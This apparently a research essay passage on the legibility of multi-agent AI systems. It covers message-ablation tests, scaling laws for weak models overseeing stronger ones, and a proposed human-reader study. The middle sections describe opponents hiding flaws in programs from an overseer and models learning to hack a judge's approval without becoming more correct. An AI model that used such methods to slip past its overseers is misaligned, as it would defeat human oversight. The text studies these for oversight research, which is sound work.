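|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Random symbols replace every message before it arrives | 0.198 |
| The message-producing part of the network receives no training | 0.171 |
| Separate networks produce messages and actions | 0.028 |

When an agent's messages were replaced with random ones, the originals could not help the other agent, yet they were just as informative about the sender. This was because the same internal layers of the network produced both the message and the action, so the two were related by accident.

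The researchers then changed only the message an agent received and calculated how much its choice of action changed. The message had almost no effect in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The rewards table already gave the agents nearly everything they could learn from the messages.

Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" to mean that a message reflects what its sender sees or does, and "positive listening" to mean that it affects the receiver. A later review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), stresses that signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore an informative message. *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a looser definition of listening that includes considering a message and then rejecting it. This is useful for language-model agents, which can weigh another agent's advice in their chain of thought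 and decide against it.

Replacing a message with another plausible one is a better test of whether it matters than removing it, since a network may fail because it was never trained with an empty channel. In the planner's system, researchers could change "31%" to "10%" in the Belford searcher's message and see whether the lead agent ranked Arden first. They could then run a second test that changed only the link. If the ranking stayed the same, a reader who thought the lead agent had relied on the source would be mistaken.

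Language-model agents write ordinary sentences and often need one another's results, so they may ignore messages much less often than these small networks did. Even so, a reader could predict every sender's next action from its messages without understanding how the group reached its result. Tests of comprehension should therefore also have readers predict what the receiver will do if a message changes.

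### Overseers and the gap in capability

Some researchers have measured how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, and how this depends on the difference in their abilities. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

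1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Each model has a rating for general ability, *g*, and separate ratings for playing each role in each game. Engels and colleagues propose that a model's rating in a game follows a curve with three parts:

- below some level *g*<sub>1</sub> it is flat, because the model is too weak to play properly
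- between *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> it rises in a straight line, with slope α
- above *g*<sub>2</sub> it is flat again, because further ability does not help, as in noughts and crosses

They found all three parts in a simple counting game. In their debate game, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source material chooses between them. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed almost flat, meaning that more capable debaters were hardly more successful at misleading judges. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

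If these slopes are right, the gap in general ability between judge and debaters does not alone determine how well oversight works. Suppose the judge's debate rating rises by one point for each point of general ability, while the debaters' ratings stay flat. If a judge with a general rating of 1,000 is right half the time when the debaters are at 1,200, a judge at 1,200 would be right 76% of the time with debaters at 1,400, even though the gap is still 200 points. Flat debater ratings would be good news for human judges, whose abilities change little from year to year, because stronger debaters would not make judging harder.

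Engels and colleagues estimate from their curves that oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games. These estimates allow for a chain of increasingly strong overseers where that would help. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so if the debate estimate involves a single step, the judge removes only (0.517 − 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.03 of the error that guessing would leave. Random players almost never win the other games, so the lower percentages there may reflect more successful oversight than in debate.

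In one of those games, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer has to find it. Stronger opponent models won more often because more of their flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape the overseer. The opponents' capability had affected the oversight score much as a group's success rate affects observers' accuracy.

Later results vary by task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well a verifier model's reaction to another model's answers separates right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions, verifiers did better the more capable they were than the answering model (correlation 0.63). The relationship was not significant on multiple-choice questions or school mathematics. On the multiple-choice questions, the best results came from pairs of models of the same size from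 different families.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies how models in training learn to win a judge's approval without becoming more correct. This could depend on the gap in ability between the model and its judge, or on the judge's own ability. The paper argues that researchers can separate these explanations only by comparing different judges at similar gaps. Its main experiments used judges at least as large as the model in training, so they do not cover a person overseeing a more capable system.

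All the overseers in these studies were models. A judge may also choose the right side because the other side made one obvious mistake, so success at oversight is closer to verification than to comprehension. The curves suggest which variables a study of people should separate, but they do not predict its result.

### A study of agents, models and readers

Developers often adopt stronger models and larger groups of agents together, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes proof. To separate their effects, researchers could run an older and a newer model in groups of one, 10 and 100 agents. All six systems would attempt the same tasks with the same total compute, so a single agent could work about 100 times as long as each member of the largest group.

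The tasks would need known answers and a level of difficulty at which the weakest system sometimes succeeded and the strongest sometimes failed. This excludes problems that only a very large group can solve, so the findings might not apply to them. The researchers would also have to decide whether "the same compute" meant the same cost or the same number of calculations, since the cost per calculation can differ between models.

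For each system, they would record the success rate and then test readers as follows:

1. Randomly assign each reader to one system and one set of tools. Half would get a searchable log, and the other half would also get an AI analyst. All would have two hours.
2. Show them the first half of several new runs, half of which went on to succeed, and ask them to predict the outcomes and what particular agents would do next.
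3. Give them complete failed runs that contain a planted fault, such as a search tool that returns monthly figures labelled as annual ones. Ask them to locate the fault and propose a repair, then test the repair over repeated runs and on new tasks.
4. Ask them to explain one run to a person who has not seen it, and give that person a prediction test.
5. Switch off the AI analyst and repeat the prediction test with new runs.

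The researchers can use the same fault in all six systems because it is in a tool rather than an agent. Another group of readers would see only the tasks and the general description of each system. Their accuracy would replace the simple guess as the baseline *b*, because it reflects what people can predict by solving the tasks themselves.

Testing six systems with two sets of tools gives 12 conditions. At 750 outcome predictions per condition, the study would need 9,000 predictions, or 450 two-hour sessions of 20 predictions each. It would need more than that because predictions by the same person are not independent. Differences in readers' expertise would add variation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim warn, and so would conversations with the analyst, for the reasons Been Kim and colleagues give in their work on agentic interpretability.

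Language models would cost less than human readers, but so far they are unreliable substitutes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used models to play customers in tests of a customer-service agent. Replacing one simulated customer with another changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Models could still help find unclear questions before the study begins.

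Success rates and comprehension scores have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The gap is better defined as 1 − *C*, the share of the baseline error that remains after people have studied the system. If the success rate rises from one system to another, the gap widens when *C* falls, for example from 0.30 to 0.20, stays constant when *C* remains at 0.30, and narrows when *C* rises to 0.40. To conclude that the gap is constant, researchers would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any large change. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, as the study of six vision models shows.

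Comparing the conditions would also help to explain a widening gap.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| *C* falls as the group grows, with either model | The interactions between agents, or the way they divide the record among many transcripts |
| *C* falls with the newer model, even for a single agent | The model's methods or its writing |
| *C* falls only in large groups that use the newer model | A combination of the two, such as agents that leave more unsaid because they share more context |
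| *C* falls for readers with a searchable log but not for those with the AI analyst | Reading and searching by hand, which better tools can partly replace |
| *C* stays high with the analyst but falls after it is switched off | People's dependence on the analyst |

The four measures may also change in different directions. Readers might locate more faults in the newer systems because the agents keep better records, but explain them less well because the methods are unfamiliar. An average could then show a constant gap even though people had improved on one measure and worsened on another, so the researchers should report each measure separately.
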